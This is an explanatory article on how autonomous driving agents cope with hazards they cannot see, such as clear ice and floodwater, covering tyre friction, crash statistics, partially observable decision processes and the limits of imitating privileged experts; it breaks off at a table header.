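# Driving agents and road hazards they cannot see: invisible ice and other hidden conditions

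## What is a hidden road hazard, and what does lost grip do to a car?

A hidden road hazard is a danger already present on the road that a driver, human or automatic, cannot detect before reaching it. The best-known example is clear ice, which most drivers call black ice. It is a thin, transparent layer of frozen water that forms when drizzle falls on a road surface below freezing, or when rain or melted snow freezes overnight. It tends to appear first on bridges, which lose heat from below as well as from above.

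A car approaches a bend at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) on a cold, clear morning, and there is a patch of transparent ice in the bend. Light passes through the ice, reflects off the dark asphalt underneath and passes back out, so the camera records asphalt. The smooth top of the ice adds some shine, but so does a film of water. An agent (the program that drives the car) that uses only camera images gets much the same picture whether the road ahead is dry, damp or frozen.

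A damp road and a frozen one can be nearly identical except in grip. Kurczyński and Zuska (2022), in *Analysis of the Impact of Invisible Road Icing on Selected Parameters*, tested a Ford Transit minibus on a closed asphalt road in Poland. They braked hard on the dry surface, then wetted it to imitate a road after rain and braked again. They repeated the test early the next morning, when the water had frozen at about −1 °C into a practically invisible layer. From about 50 km/h, the minibus stopped in 12.4 m on dry asphalt, 11.1 m on wet asphalt and 46.4 m on the ice.

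### Friction and slip

Nearly all the force that slows or turns a car comes from the four small patches where its tyres touch the road. The friction coefficient, μ, is the largest horizontal force a tyre can exert on the road divided by the load on the tyre. If μ is 0.8, a tyre carrying 4,000 newtons can push sideways, forwards or backwards with at most 3,200 newtons. On a level road, the whole car can therefore accelerate in any horizontal direction at no more than μg, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². Dividing a car's deceleration in an emergency stop by g gives an estimate of μ, which is shown for the minibus in the last column below.

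| Surface | Braking distance from about 50 km/h | Average deceleration | Implied μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 12.4 m | 8.21 m/s² | 0.84 |
| Wet asphalt, no puddles | 11.1 m | about 9.2 m/s² | 0.94 |
| Thin clear ice | 46.4 m | 2.27 m/s² | 0.23 |

The value for ice is probably high, because the layer was thin and the tyres damaged it during the tests. When Kurczyński and Zuska repeated the stops from about 30 km/h, right after the faster runs, the average deceleration on ice had risen to 2.87 m/s². They cite earlier tests on thick, undamaged black ice that gave 1.18 to 2.55 m/s², or a μ of roughly 0.12 to 0.26. In another test they cite, a vehicle on smooth ice could accelerate at only 0.78 m/s², which implies a μ of about 0.08. Other work they cite puts μ at 0.18 to 0.31 on snow, 0.06 to 0.17 on mixed ice and snow, and 0.7 to 0.9 on dry asphalt. *Safe Driving Distance and Speed for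 Collision Avoidance in Connected Vehicles* gives braking distances from 20 km/h of 15.7 m on ice and 1.7 m on dry asphalt, and the distance on ice corresponds to a μ of about 0.1. Values of 0.8 for a good dry road and 0.1 for slippery ice are therefore reasonable round numbers, although real ice varies by a factor of two or three around 0.1.

The wet result also calls for caution, since few drivers would expect a wet road to grip better than a dry one. Kurczyński and Zuska suggest that the water had washed away dust and cooled the tyres, but calculations in *On the nature of surface roughness with application to contact mechanics* show tyres losing about 20 to 30% of their friction on wet asphalt. Locked-wheel tests in *A Procedure for Determining Tire-Road Friction Characteristics* showed that friction on paved roads fell as speed rose, and fell less on dry surfaces. Even with a 30% loss,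 a damp road has several times the grip of an icy one, so an agent that mistakes ice for damp asphalt makes a far worse error than one that mistakes damp asphalt for dry.

Slip is the mismatch between how a tyre turns or points and how the car actually moves. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (Oeltjen, Sobolewski et al., 2025) describes it with two quantities. The slip ratio compares the speed of the tyre's rim with the car's speed over the ground; a locked wheel on a moving car is the extreme case. The slip angle is the angle between where the tyre points and where it travels. In ordinary driving both are small, and the tyre's force grows roughly in proportion to them. As slip increases, the force levels off, and further braking or steering produces more slip but hardly any more force. Losing grip means reaching this point, which on ice happens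 at a small fraction of the force available on a dry road.

Ordinary driving stays far below the limit on either surface, so a car can roll straight across ice without any sign of trouble. Oeltjen and colleagues point out that standard onboard sensors do not measure μ directly. The limit becomes apparent only when the car needs more force than the road can supply.

### One budget for braking and cornering

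The limit applies to braking and cornering together. If a tyre pushes along its length with force F_x and sideways with force F_y while carrying a load F_z, then

√(F_x² + F_y²) ≤ μF_z.

On a graph with braking force on one axis and cornering force on the other, the combinations a tyre can produce fill a circle of radius μF_z, which engineers call the friction circle. A tyre that uses all its grip for cornering has none left for braking, and vice versa.

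Suppose that the bend in the example has a radius of 50 m. To follow it at 15 m/s, the car needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r, or 4.5 m/s². On a dry road with μ = 0.8 the budget is 7.8 m/s², which leaves √(7.8² − 4.5²), about 6.4 m/s², for braking. The driver can take the bend and still brake quite hard. On ice with μ = 0.1 the budget is 0.98 m/s², less than a quarter of what the bend alone requires. The tightest curve that the car can follow at that speed has a radius of about 230 m. After one second on the ice it is about 1.8 m outside its intended line, which on many roads puts it in the opposite lane or on the verge. Braking makes things worse in the short run, because each bit of force that goes into slowing the car comes out of the little that was turning it. (The calculation treats the car as a single point. A real car may also spin, if the rear tyres lose grip before the front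 ones.)

The minibus tests give a rough check on the idea that braking and cornering share one grip limit. Kurczyński and Zuska also had the driver circle at the highest speed that kept the vehicle stable. On ice, the sideways acceleration averaged 2.65 m/s² to the left and 2.30 to the right, close to the 2.27 reached in braking, as expected if the grip limit is the same in every direction. On dry asphalt, it averaged only 4.56 and 4.16 m/s², against 8.21 in braking. Something other than tyre grip probably limited cornering there, since the minibus is tall and its electronic stability control was on.

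### How much speed the loss of grip costs

Two short formulas turn μ into distances and speeds. A car of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv², and the brakes can remove it only through a friction force of at most μmg acting over the braking distance d. Setting ½mv² equal to μmgd and cancelling the mass gives

d = v²/(2μg).

From 20 m/s (72 km/h), the braking distance is about 25 m on a dry road (μ = 0.8) and 204 m on ice (μ = 0.1). Neither figure includes the distance the car travels before the brakes act, which is 20 m for each second of delay on any surface. A car that begins to brake 26 m before an obstacle stops just short of it on the dry road but hits it at nearly 19 m/s on the ice.

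For a bend of radius r, the sideways force that the car needs is mv²/r, which again cannot exceed μmg. The highest possible speed is therefore

v = √(μgr).

On a flat curve with a 50 m radius, a car can corner without sliding at up to about 20 m/s when the friction coefficient μ is 0.8, but only about 7 m/s (25 km/h) when μ is 0.1.

An eightfold loss of friction makes the stopping distance eight times as long, but because that distance depends on the square of speed, the driver can restore the original distance by cutting speed by a factor of √8, about 2.8. The same reduction restores the margin in the bend. A car travelling at 7 m/s would therefore be safe on both surfaces in these examples, but it would travel at about a third of the speed a dry road allows, on every bend and every day of the year. Moderate reductions also help a good deal. In the Polish tests, slowing from about 50 to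 about 30 km/h shortened the stop on ice from 46.4 to 12.9 m, a factor of 3.6. By the formula, the change of speed alone accounts for a factor of about 2.8, and the wear of the ice probably explains most of the rest.

### What the crash figures show

South Korea has recent official figures that count ice on the road itself. Segye Ilbo's *“회사 다녀올게” 시동 거는 당신…겨울 아침 출근길이 더 위험하다* (2026) reports 4,620 crashes on frosty or icy roads from 2021 to 2025, with 81 deaths, based on data from the Korea Road Traffic Authority, which includes black ice in the category. The yearly count fell from 1,204 in 2021 to 646 in 2024, then rose about 60% to 1,035 in 2025. Icy-road crashes make up only about 0.5% of all crashes in the country. Of these, 78% happen in December and January, and 35% happen between 6 and 10 in the morning, when ice from the night is still on the road and people are driving to work. Only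 16% of other crashes happen in those hours.

Crashes on icy roads are also deadlier. Asia Business Daily's *Fatality Rate of Icy Road Accidents on Bridges and Overpasses* describes an earlier analysis by the same authority, covering 2020 to 2024. It found 2.0 deaths per 100 crashes on icy roads and 5.9 on icy bridges, compared with 1.3 on dry roads.

In Texas, by contrast, crashes on ice were less often fatal than crashes on dry roads in 2025 (0.24% against 0.66%). According to TxDOT's *Road Surface Conditions for Crashes 2025* (2026), the state's police recorded 538,860 crashes that year, of which 1,654 (about 0.3%) were on ice. Four of the crashes on ice were fatal. That is too few to support a conclusion, and data from a warm state with few icy days are weak evidence about places with long winters.

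National figures for the United States are harder to use because the main tables sort crashes by the weather at the time, not by the state of the road. The Federal Highway Administration's *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?* gives yearly averages for 2019 to 2023 of nearly 745,000 weather-related crashes and 3,807 deaths, with 407 of those deaths in snow, sleet, hail or freezing rain. It lists 219,942 crashes in those freezing conditions but also gives their share of weather-related crashes as 18%, which would be only about 134,000. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Winter Weather Driving Tips* gives an estimated 101,390 police-reported crashes in snow or sleet for 2023, which is closer to the lower number.

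More important for clear ice, the weather tables omit a car that slides off a frozen bridge under a blue sky. Older figures in FHWA's *Road Weather Management Program* suggest the size of this gap, with over 1,300 deaths a year on snowy, slushy or icy pavement, compared with nearly 900 during snowfall or sleet.

These counts show that only a small share of all crashes involve ice, and that those crashes are concentrated in particular months, hours and places. An agent could know the month, hour and place even when its camera does not show the ice. The counts do not separate ice the driver could see from ice the driver could not. They also do not include how far people drove on ice, so they do not give a risk per kilometre.

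### Ice, parked cars and floodwater

Clear ice is a hidden hazard because the agent can see the road but not how slippery it is. Examining an ordinary camera image more closely does not help, and neither does driving closer. Specialised sensors can sometimes detect ice, but an agent without them has only indirect clues, such as temperature and shade, until its tyres reach the ice.

A pedestrian behind a parked van is a hidden object, but the van is visible in the image and shows where a pedestrian might be. The agent can slow down beside the van, or move out a little to see around it, and then find out whether anyone is there. The image has no similar cue for a patch of ice, which could be on any stretch of cold road. The two dangers can also occur together. A car travelling at 10 m/s needs about 6 m to brake to a stop on a dry road and about 51 m on ice, so a speed that is slow enough for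 passing the van on a dry street may be far too high on a frozen one.

An agent can see water across the road from far enough away to stop, but it cannot see whether the water is 2 cm deep or 60 cm, or whether the road underneath is still there. Even shallow water varies in how much it reduces grip. *muSync-GS* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) generates driving videos using a model of wet roads in which friction falls exponentially as the film of water thickens, from the dry value towards the value for a flooded surface. Texas recorded 1,966 crashes in standing water in 2025, 11 of them fatal, and both figures are higher than those for ice. Flooded roads have also led to a recall at the driverless-taxi company Waymo. The agent has to judge which water to cross, because refusing all of it would mean stopping for harmless puddles, and accepting all of it would sooner or later mean driving into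 a flood.

### How a driving agent learns

Many times a second, a driving agent receives an *observation*, the data from its sensors, such as a camera image and perhaps the car's speed. It then outputs an *action*, a setting for the steering, throttle and brakes. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. Today it is usually a neural network, a very large formula whose numbers are adjusted during training.

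*Reinforcement learning* does this by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number that its designers have chosen to express what they want. They might give one point for every metre of progress and take away a hundred for leaving the road. What counts in the end is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a whole drive. Most methods give later rewards a little less weight, so that the return is

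r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where γ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a penalty that arrives 100 steps after the action that caused it counts for about 37% of its face value. The learning method tries many actions and makes those that led to higher returns more likely. Nobody tells the agent that ice exists or what to do about it. It learns about ice only by sliding on it, and only as far as the slides change its returns.

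Letting a car slide off real roads thousands of times is not feasible, so most such training takes place in a *simulator*, a program that computes how the car moves after each action and what the camera would then show. In a simulator, the designers can place ice wherever they like and set μ exactly. Recorded driving is a poor substitute because, as Chen and colleagues note, emergency braking on wet or snowy roads is costly and dangerous to record, and ordinary driving datasets rarely include the road's friction. They also criticise methods that add snow to an existing video but leave the car moving as it did on the dry road. To represent clear ice, the simulator must do the opposite and change the car's motion but not the picture.

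The *state* of the world is everything that determines what happens next, including the car's position and speed and the friction under each tyre. When the agent's observation is not enough to determine the state, the agent faces *partial observability*. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) uses a self-driving car on possibly icy roads as its leading example of this difficulty, and describes the ice as "typically hard to spot in advance".

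The consequence follows from the definitions. Write h for the sensors, which turn a state s into an observation h(s), and π for the policy, which turns that observation into an action. If the dry bend and the icy bend produce the same image, then h(dry) = h(icy), and therefore

π(h(dry)) = π(h(icy)).

The agent does the same thing at both bends or, if its policy involves chance, picks each action with the same probability at both. A policy with memory can also use earlier observations and actions, and a small slide two bends ago is a reason to expect another. But if nothing earlier in the drive differs either, the two histories are identical until the front tyres touch the ice. Until then, no amount of training can make the agent slow down for the icy bend but not the dry one.

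## How should a car be driven when it cannot tell whether there is ice ahead?

A dry bend and an icy one can look the same, so the agent has to choose its speed based on the odds of ice and what it has noticed earlier in the drive. A small example with invented numbers shows how.

A route consists of many short sections. One day in a hundred is icy. On an icy day, each section has a one-in-five chance of ice, independently of the others. On other days there is no ice. The agent drives each section either fast or slowly. Driving fast saves 1 unit of time, but hitting ice at speed carries a penalty of 1,000 units. Driving slowly saves no time but is safe on any surface. All sections look alike on camera. At the end of each section, the agent learns whether it had ice. This assumption is generous, because ordinary driving may reveal very little about grip.

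At the start of the day, the chance of ice on the next section is 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2%. Driving that section fast gains 1 unit but loses 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 units on average, so the agent should go slowly. The gain and the average loss are equal when the risk is 0.1%.

### States, observations and beliefs

Researchers call a problem of this kind a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the present state and the chosen action fix the probabilities of everything that follows, and the agent can see the state. In a POMDP it cannot. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a POMDP by six components:

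- The states, S. In the example, a state specifies whether the day is icy, where the ice lies and how far the car has got.
- The actions, A, which here are fast and slow.
- The transition function, T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Here only the car's position changes.
- The reward function, R(s, a). A slow section earns 0, a fast one without ice earns 1, and a fast one with ice earns 1 − 1,000 = −999.
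- The observations, Ω. Here they are the camera image, which is always the same, and the news that the last section did or did not have ice.
- The observation function, O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

The agent's *belief*, b, assigns a probability to each state. After every action and observation the agent revises it by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

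The sum is the probability of being in s′ before the new observation arrives. The agent multiplies it by the probability of getting that observation in s′, then divides by the denominator so that the results add up to 1.

In the example a single number is enough, the probability b that the day is icy, and the risk on the next section is 0.2b. An icy day produces an ice-free section with probability 0.8 and any other day does so with certainty, so after an ice-free section

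b′ = 0.8b / (0.8b + 1 − b).

Lecture slides from MIT apply the same formula to a treasure hunt, where each failed search makes it less likely that the site holds treasure. The table below applies the formula to the road.

| What the agent has found so far | Probability that the day is icy | Risk on the next section | Average gain from driving it fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% | 0.20% | −1.0 |
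| 1 ice-free section | 0.80% | 0.16% | −0.6 |
| 3 ice-free sections | 0.51% | 0.103% | −0.03 |
| 4 ice-free sections | 0.41% | 0.08% | +0.2 |
| 10 ice-free sections | 0.11% | 0.02% | +0.8 |
| One slip on ice | 100% | 20% | −199 |

After four ice-free sections, the risk is just below the threshold and the agent can speed up. After ten, it is about 0.02%, well below the threshold. Ice occurs only on icy days, so a single slip shows that the day is icy. The risk then jumps to 20%, and the agent should drive slowly for the rest of the day, however many ice-free sections it has already covered.

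Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a properly computed belief contains everything useful in the agent's past, so a car should take the same action after any two drives that lead to the same belief. The idea goes back to the 1960s. Sawaki and Ichikawa (1978), in *Optimal Control for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes over an Infinite Horizon*, report that Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) dealt with control problems with hidden states, for finite numbers of states and actions and a limited number of steps. They credit the mathematician Dynkin with showing that the probabilities that make up the belief summarise the whole past.

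How long the agent should wait before speeding up depends on the stakes and on the quality of the evidence. If the penalty for hitting ice were 10,000 units, it would need to see 14 ice-free sections first. With the original penalty, it would need seven if it noticed only half of the ice it drove over. Kaelbling and colleagues found the same pattern in a puzzle about two doors, one with a tiger behind it. Opening the wrong door carries a penalty of 100, opening the right one earns 10, and each listen carries a penalty of 1. When listening gives the right answer 85% of the time, the best policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard behind one door two more times than behind the other. When listening is right only 65% of the time, the difference has to be five.

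### Paying for information

So far the agent has learned as much at low speed as at high speed, so it only had to compare the gain and the risk on the next section of road. That changes if slow driving reveals nothing about the road. Starting at a risk of 0.2%, the agent would drive slowly, learn nothing and therefore keep driving slowly forever.

Over a route of 100 sections, the car could do much better on average by driving fast until it first hit ice. On 99 days out of 100 it would save 100 units. On the icy day it would cover about five sections before losing 1,000 units. The average saving is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (5 − 1,000), or about 89 units per drive. Driving fast loses a little on average in the early sections, but each section the car passes without hitting ice makes ice less likely on the next.

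This policy follows from the rewards as stated, though few people would accept a car that finds out about an icy day by crashing. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that every action in a POMDP both changes the world and yields information. In their example, a robot learns that it is in a dead end by running into the wall. A car that could brake firmly for a moment at low speed, on a straight and empty stretch, would get similar information with far less risk. If the designer leaves that option out of the action set, or sets the penalty for a crash too low, the agent may well test the road at full speed.

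### What memory is worth

A policy without memory must respond the same way to identical images, so here it must keep one speed throughout. Driving fast loses an average of 1 unit per section, so the best speed is slow, with an average saving of zero.

Choosing at random does not help here. A policy that drives a fraction q of the sections fast loses q units per section, so the loss is smallest when q is 0. Randomness helps a great deal in other problems. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan's *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* describes two states that look the same but need opposite actions. The right action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong one gives −R and leaves it in place. An agent that always takes the same action receives R at most once, then −R at every step. Choosing by coin toss raises the average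 reward to zero. An agent that could see the state would receive R at every step. Since R can be any size, there is no limit to how much reward an agent can lose by being unable to tell just two states apart.

Even so, *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partly observable problems, although finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on every large problem. The paper attributes the proof to Michael Littman, who co-wrote the tiger puzzle. How well a memoryless policy does depends greatly on what the observation contains. The next table gives the average saving over a route of 100 sections under different assumptions, again supposing that the agent learns whether each section had ice, whichever speed it chooses.

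| What the agent can use | Average saving per drive |
|---|---|
| Camera image only | 0 |
| Image and a thermometer that rules out ice on 90 days in 100 | 90 |
| Image and memory of earlier sections | 91 |
| Image, thermometer and memory | 97 |
| A reliable report each morning on whether the day is icy | 99 |
| A sensor that sees every patch of ice | 99.8 |

The figure for memory assumes that the car drives four sections slowly and the rest fast until it first slips. On a day without ice, this saves 96 units. On an icy day, the four slow sections fail to reveal the ice with probability 0.8⁴, about 41%, and the car then loses about 995 units. The average saving is therefore 0.99 × 96 − 0.01 × 0.41 × 995, or about 91 units.

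In this example, a thermometer helps almost as much as a memory, and a perfect ice sensor adds very little to a reliable daily report. The ranking depends on the numbers, especially how rare icy days are. If half the days on a route were icy, the daily report would save only 50 units per drive, while the sensor would save 90.

The memory can be very simple. Here the agent needs only a count from zero to four and a record of whether it has slipped. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the tiger puzzle also reduces to a small counter, but they add that nobody can say in advance how large the counter must be for a new problem. In a real car the history is a stream of images, speeds and wheel movements. Designers usually summarize it with a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of numbers forward from each moment to the next. Those numbers are not guaranteed to amount to a correct belief,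 and do so only as far as training rewards it.

### Ice rates the agent does not know

The agent in the example knew that one day in a hundred is icy and that a fifth of the sections have ice on such a day. It was uncertain only about whether the day was icy. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) introduced a framework for this kind of uncertainty. A hidden-parameter MDP is a family of similar tasks that differ in a few unseen numbers, θ, which are drawn at random at the start of each task and stay fixed until the next. An agent that knows θ has nothing else to infer. For the car, θ is the day's ice rate, either 0 or 20%, and the exact position of each patch is random given that rate. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs Transferable Model-based RL in a Handful of Trials* (2020) lists surface friction among its examples of hidden parameters and also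 lets the reward vary with them.

The assumption that θ stays fixed is convenient but doubtful on a winter morning. Suppose that an ice-free road has a 0.2% chance of turning icy at each new section, perhaps because the car is climbing into colder air. A good section lowers the agent's belief that the road is icy from 1% to 0.8%, but the chance of a change raises it back to 1%, so the agent could drive a thousand good sections and still have no reason to speed up.

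*Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (Murillo-González and Liu, 2025) studies a wheeled ground robot that cannot identify the terrain under it. The same command, given from what looks like the same position, moves the robot quite differently on different ground. The method continually estimates how the robot responds to commands, checks for changes in that response, and adds a label for the current pattern to the inputs of the robot's model of its own motion. In simulation and on real terrain, the robot learned from less data and performed better than both standard reinforcement learning and physics-based controllers. However, the robot recognises a new surface by how it moves, so it must already be on the surface to recognise it.

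The agent may also not know the rates themselves. In the *Bayes-adaptive* version of the problem, it starts with a range of possible rules for how the world behaves, assigns each a probability, and revises those probabilities with experience. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris explain that treating the unknown rules as part of the hidden state turns learning in an unknown world into planning in a known POMDP. For example, an agent might start with an estimate of one icy day in a hundred and give it as much weight as a hundred days of experience. If three of the next hundred days were icy, its estimate would rise to four in two hundred, or 2%. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) contrasts the Bayes-adaptive approach, which can reason about hidden structure more freely, with hidden-parameter models, which commit in advance to a particular set of hidden variables. With that freedom, however, the number of possible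 worlds to track soon becomes unmanageable.

Experience can remove only part of the uncertainty. After enough winters the agent will know the ice rate very accurately, but it still will not know whether there is ice around the next bend. Jiang and colleagues call features like the presence of ice on a particular bend *aleatoric parameters*, because the agent remains uncertain about them however long it trains. Uncertainty about the ice rate is *epistemic*, meaning that more data would remove it.

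### How limited training hides what the camera shows

Suppose that ice does leave a faint trace in the image, enough for a perfect observer to recognise it every time. The task is then fully visible, and in principle the agent needs no memory. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that in practice it may still need memory. An agent that has trained on a limited number of roads cannot know exactly which traces mean ice on a new road, because many rules fit the images it trained on but disagree about the new ones. For the agent, the right rule is a hidden state. They call this an *epistemic POMDP*, in which each new drive takes place in one of the worlds that fit the training data, and the agent cannot see which one.

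The paper demonstrates the problem with pictures of clothing. The agent has to name the item in a picture, loses a point for each wrong answer, and keeps guessing until it is right. On the training pictures, the best strategy is to name the item correctly on the first guess, and DQN, a standard learning method, learned to do that. When it misread a new picture, it repeated the same wrong answer at every step. Switching to random guesses after the first mistake gave better results, and so did trying the labels in order from most to least likely. An agent without memory does best by choosing labels at random, each with a chance proportional to the square root of its probability. If two labels have probabilities of 80% and 20%, it should try the likelier one two-thirds of the time.

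A driving agent could make the same mistake. In training, it learns to tell icy patches from dry road on its practice tracks and to drive fast wherever it sees no ice. On a new road, it slides on a patch it had taken for dry asphalt, recovers, and takes the next identical patch just as fast. It always judged the road correctly in training, so it never needed to respond to evidence that it was wrong.

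Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the best policy under this kind of uncertainty may include actions that would be wrong in each of the possible worlds. The brake test, for example, wastes time if the agent knows the road is dry, and is unnecessary if it knows the road is icy, since it should then just drive slowly. The test is worthwhile only when the agent does not know, so training that rewards the best action in each simulated world separately will tend to remove it.

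The paper's experiments support the general argument, but they did not test driving. Agents trained on 200 levels of each of four simple video games and were then tested on new levels. The paper's method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the levels and penalises them for disagreeing. It did clearly better than PPO, a widely used learning method, in three of the games and about as well in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO's results on new mazes fell during training and ended below those of the untrained policy it had started from. LEEP avoided this decline. The paper acknowledges that four policies only crudely approximate all the worlds that fit the data. The argument also concerns agents whose training is too limited to show which of those worlds they are in, and the experiments do not show how much of the problem would remain after training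 on millions of varied roads.

### Does the agent have to learn from experience?

An agent can handle hidden ice without having slid on it in training, as the speed-choice example shows. That example involves no learning. Someone wrote down the ice rates and how bad each outcome would be, and the speed was calculated from these using Bayes' rule. Kaelbling and colleagues assume throughout that the agent has a complete and correct model of its world. Engineers know the physics of friction well, and Jiang and colleagues note that the true rates of hidden conditions are often available beforehand from data. Even a hand-written rule such as "drive slowly below 3 °C until several brake tests have gone well" would provide much of the benefit.

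The argument for learning from experience is that hand-written models are wrong in ways that matter. For example, if one day in twenty were icy, the agent should wait for 11 ice-free sections before speeding up. An agent using the old ice rate would speed up after four, at a risk of 0.42%, four times the threshold. Training data can correct this error if ice is as common in the data as on the real road. The assumption that sections are independent is probably worse. Bridges freeze first, so ten ice-free sections of open road are weak evidence that the bridge after them is clear. An engineer can add rules for bridges, shade, altitude and leaking pipes, but a learning agent could pick up such patterns without anyone having thought of them, if its simulator or data contain them.

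A car's behaviour near the limit of grip is also hard to express in a formula. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris warn that formulas derived by hand for the effect of hidden parameters will in most cases be "brittle at best". They tested whether earlier experience helps, using a simulated cart that balances poles of different weights and lengths. A model with only 50 observations of the current pole had an average squared prediction error of 0.0084. One that also used earlier data from seven other settings had an error of 0.00026, about 30 times smaller. A model that pooled all the data and ignored the differences between poles reached 0.00027, so most of the gain came from having more data. Inferring the hidden parameters made a large difference only in predicting the changes in speed that depend on the pole, where it cut the error by a further factor of three to six.

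Learning also works well in combination with hand-built reasoning. In *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning*, Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and Michiardi (2022) simulated a car turning left across oncoming traffic without knowing whether the other drivers would give way. The car had two learned policies, one fast and one cautious. A hand-built planner discarded any assumption about the other drivers that their speeds had already contradicted, simulated both policies under the remaining assumptions, and picked the one less likely to crash. This made the car much safer with little loss of performance. Half of the cautious policy's training drives started from situations the fast policy had got into, since the cautious policy would have to take over from there.

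Taking over is much harder on ice. In the earlier example of a 50 m bend taken at 15 m/s, the ice supplies less than a quarter of the sideways force the car needs, and even a well-trained policy cannot obtain more. If the patch is 10 m long, the car crosses it in two-thirds of a second and drifts about 0.8 m outwards. Back on dry asphalt, it drifts about as far again before the tyres stop the drift. An agent practised at catching slides may well keep the car in its lane, but wrong steering or braking may spin it. If the patch is 30 m long, the car is 7 m off its line before it reaches dry road. Slowing from 15 m/s to a safe 7 m/s takes 11 m on dry road but 90 m on ice, so the agent has to brake before it reaches the patch.

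## Can an agent learn to handle hidden hazards by copying good drivers?

A designer can have a simulated car copy a good driver instead of letting it crash thousands of times. In *imitation learning*, engineers record what the cameras showed and what a demonstrator did with the wheel and pedals, then adjust a neural network until it produces similar actions from similar images. The simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, treats every recorded moment as a separate example. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) credits ALVINN, a system from 1989, and NVIDIA's later PilotNet with showing that a network can map camera images directly to steering.

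Copying works if the images contain whatever the demonstrator was reacting to. With hidden hazards they often do not.

### What the demonstrator knows

*A review of human sensory dynamics* (Nash, Cole and Bigler, 2016) lists two main senses besides sight that drivers use to control speed and direction. The balance organs of the inner ear detect head movements, and sensors in the skin, muscles and joints detect pressure, limb position and muscle tension. According to *Visuoinertial and visual feedback in online steering control*, vision is best at detecting sustained motion and the inner ear at detecting acceleration. A driver may therefore feel a slide begin, through the seat and steering wheel, before the view through the windscreen changes much. A camera would record the driver's correction without the feeling that prompted it.

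Missing information does no harm if something else in the recording reveals it. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example in which a driver reacts to car horns and the learner has no microphone. If the learner's cameras show all the surrounding cars, it can work out when a horn sounded and match the driver's performance exactly. Without a side camera, no policy scores better than 0.5, against 1 for the driver.

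In a simulator the difference in knowledge can be much larger, because an expert program can read the true state of the world directly, including the friction under each tyre. Such a program, called a *privileged expert*, is much easier to build than a good camera-based driver. A common method, known as "learning by cheating", is therefore to build the expert first and then train a camera-based student to copy it.

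### One icy section in sixteen

Suppose every section of a route looks the same on camera and has an independent one-in-sixteen chance of being icy. A privileged expert reads the friction, brakes before each icy section and drives fast on the rest. The student has to copy the expert using only the camera images.

If the student outputs a probability of braking, the best fit to the data is 1/16 on every section. If it outputs a brake pressure b between 0 and 1, and training penalises the square of its error, the average penalty is

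(1/16)(1 − b)² + (15/16)b².

The average squared error is smallest at b = 1/16, so the student brakes very lightly everywhere. If training penalises the absolute error instead, the best fit is never to brake.

The next table uses the rewards from the earlier speed-choice example, where driving a section fast saves 1 unit and hitting ice at speed carries a penalty of 1,000.

| Policy | Sections where it does what the expert does | Average saving over 16 sections |
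|---|---|---|
| Privileged expert | 100% | 15 |
| Never brakes | 94% | −984 |
| Brakes at random on 1 section in 16 | 88% | −923 |
| Slows down for every section | 6% | 0 |

The last policy in the table is the best one available to the student, even though it resembles the expert least. The policy that agrees with the expert most often is the worst, and a designer who judged the student by agreement would choose it.

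More demonstrations do not help, because they only bring the student's estimate of the braking rate closer to 1/16, which is the wrong answer. The estimate will typically be about 2 percentage points away from 1/16 with 160 recorded sections, and about 0.2 away with 16,000. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, point out that a student's imitation error cannot fall to zero if the expert acts differently in states that look identical to the student. Here the squared error stays at 15/256, or about 0.06, however much data there is. The data also contain no example of the right behaviour, because the expert never slows down for a section it knows to be dry.

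### Experiments on the imitation gap

Weihs, Jain and colleagues named this problem the *imitation gap* in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020). The gap is the difference between the teacher's policy and the one a student learns by copying it. They prove that a perfectly trained student averages the teacher's actions over all the states it can't tell apart, which is where the 1/16 comes from.

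One imitation-learning test has the same structure as the icy road. An agent faces several doors. The first opens with a long code and gives a reward of 1. The others are unlocked. One of them gives 2 and the rest give −2, and the good one changes at random each time. A teacher that is given the location of the good door always opens it. A student that copies the teacher without this information picks among the unlocked doors at random. With four doors in total, its average reward is −2/3. It never learns the code because the teacher never enters it. In the experiment, pure imitation scored −0.59.

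In a second test, a student that could see only a few squares around it searched a grid for a goal. Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher could see and trained 25 students for each combination of teacher and student sight. Students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did, and much worse when it saw even slightly farther. But the largest differences in sight did not always produce the worst results.

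Mammadov and colleagues ran similar tests with newer methods. In their Corners task, the goal is in one of four corners, and only the teacher is given its location. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees obstacles on all sides, while the student sees only the three squares in front of it and must turn to see more. In CollectHealth, the agent moves through a simulated 3D room. The table gives success rates for students whose teachers succeeded 99 to 100% of the time. DAgger and RAIL are explained below.

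| How the student learned | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
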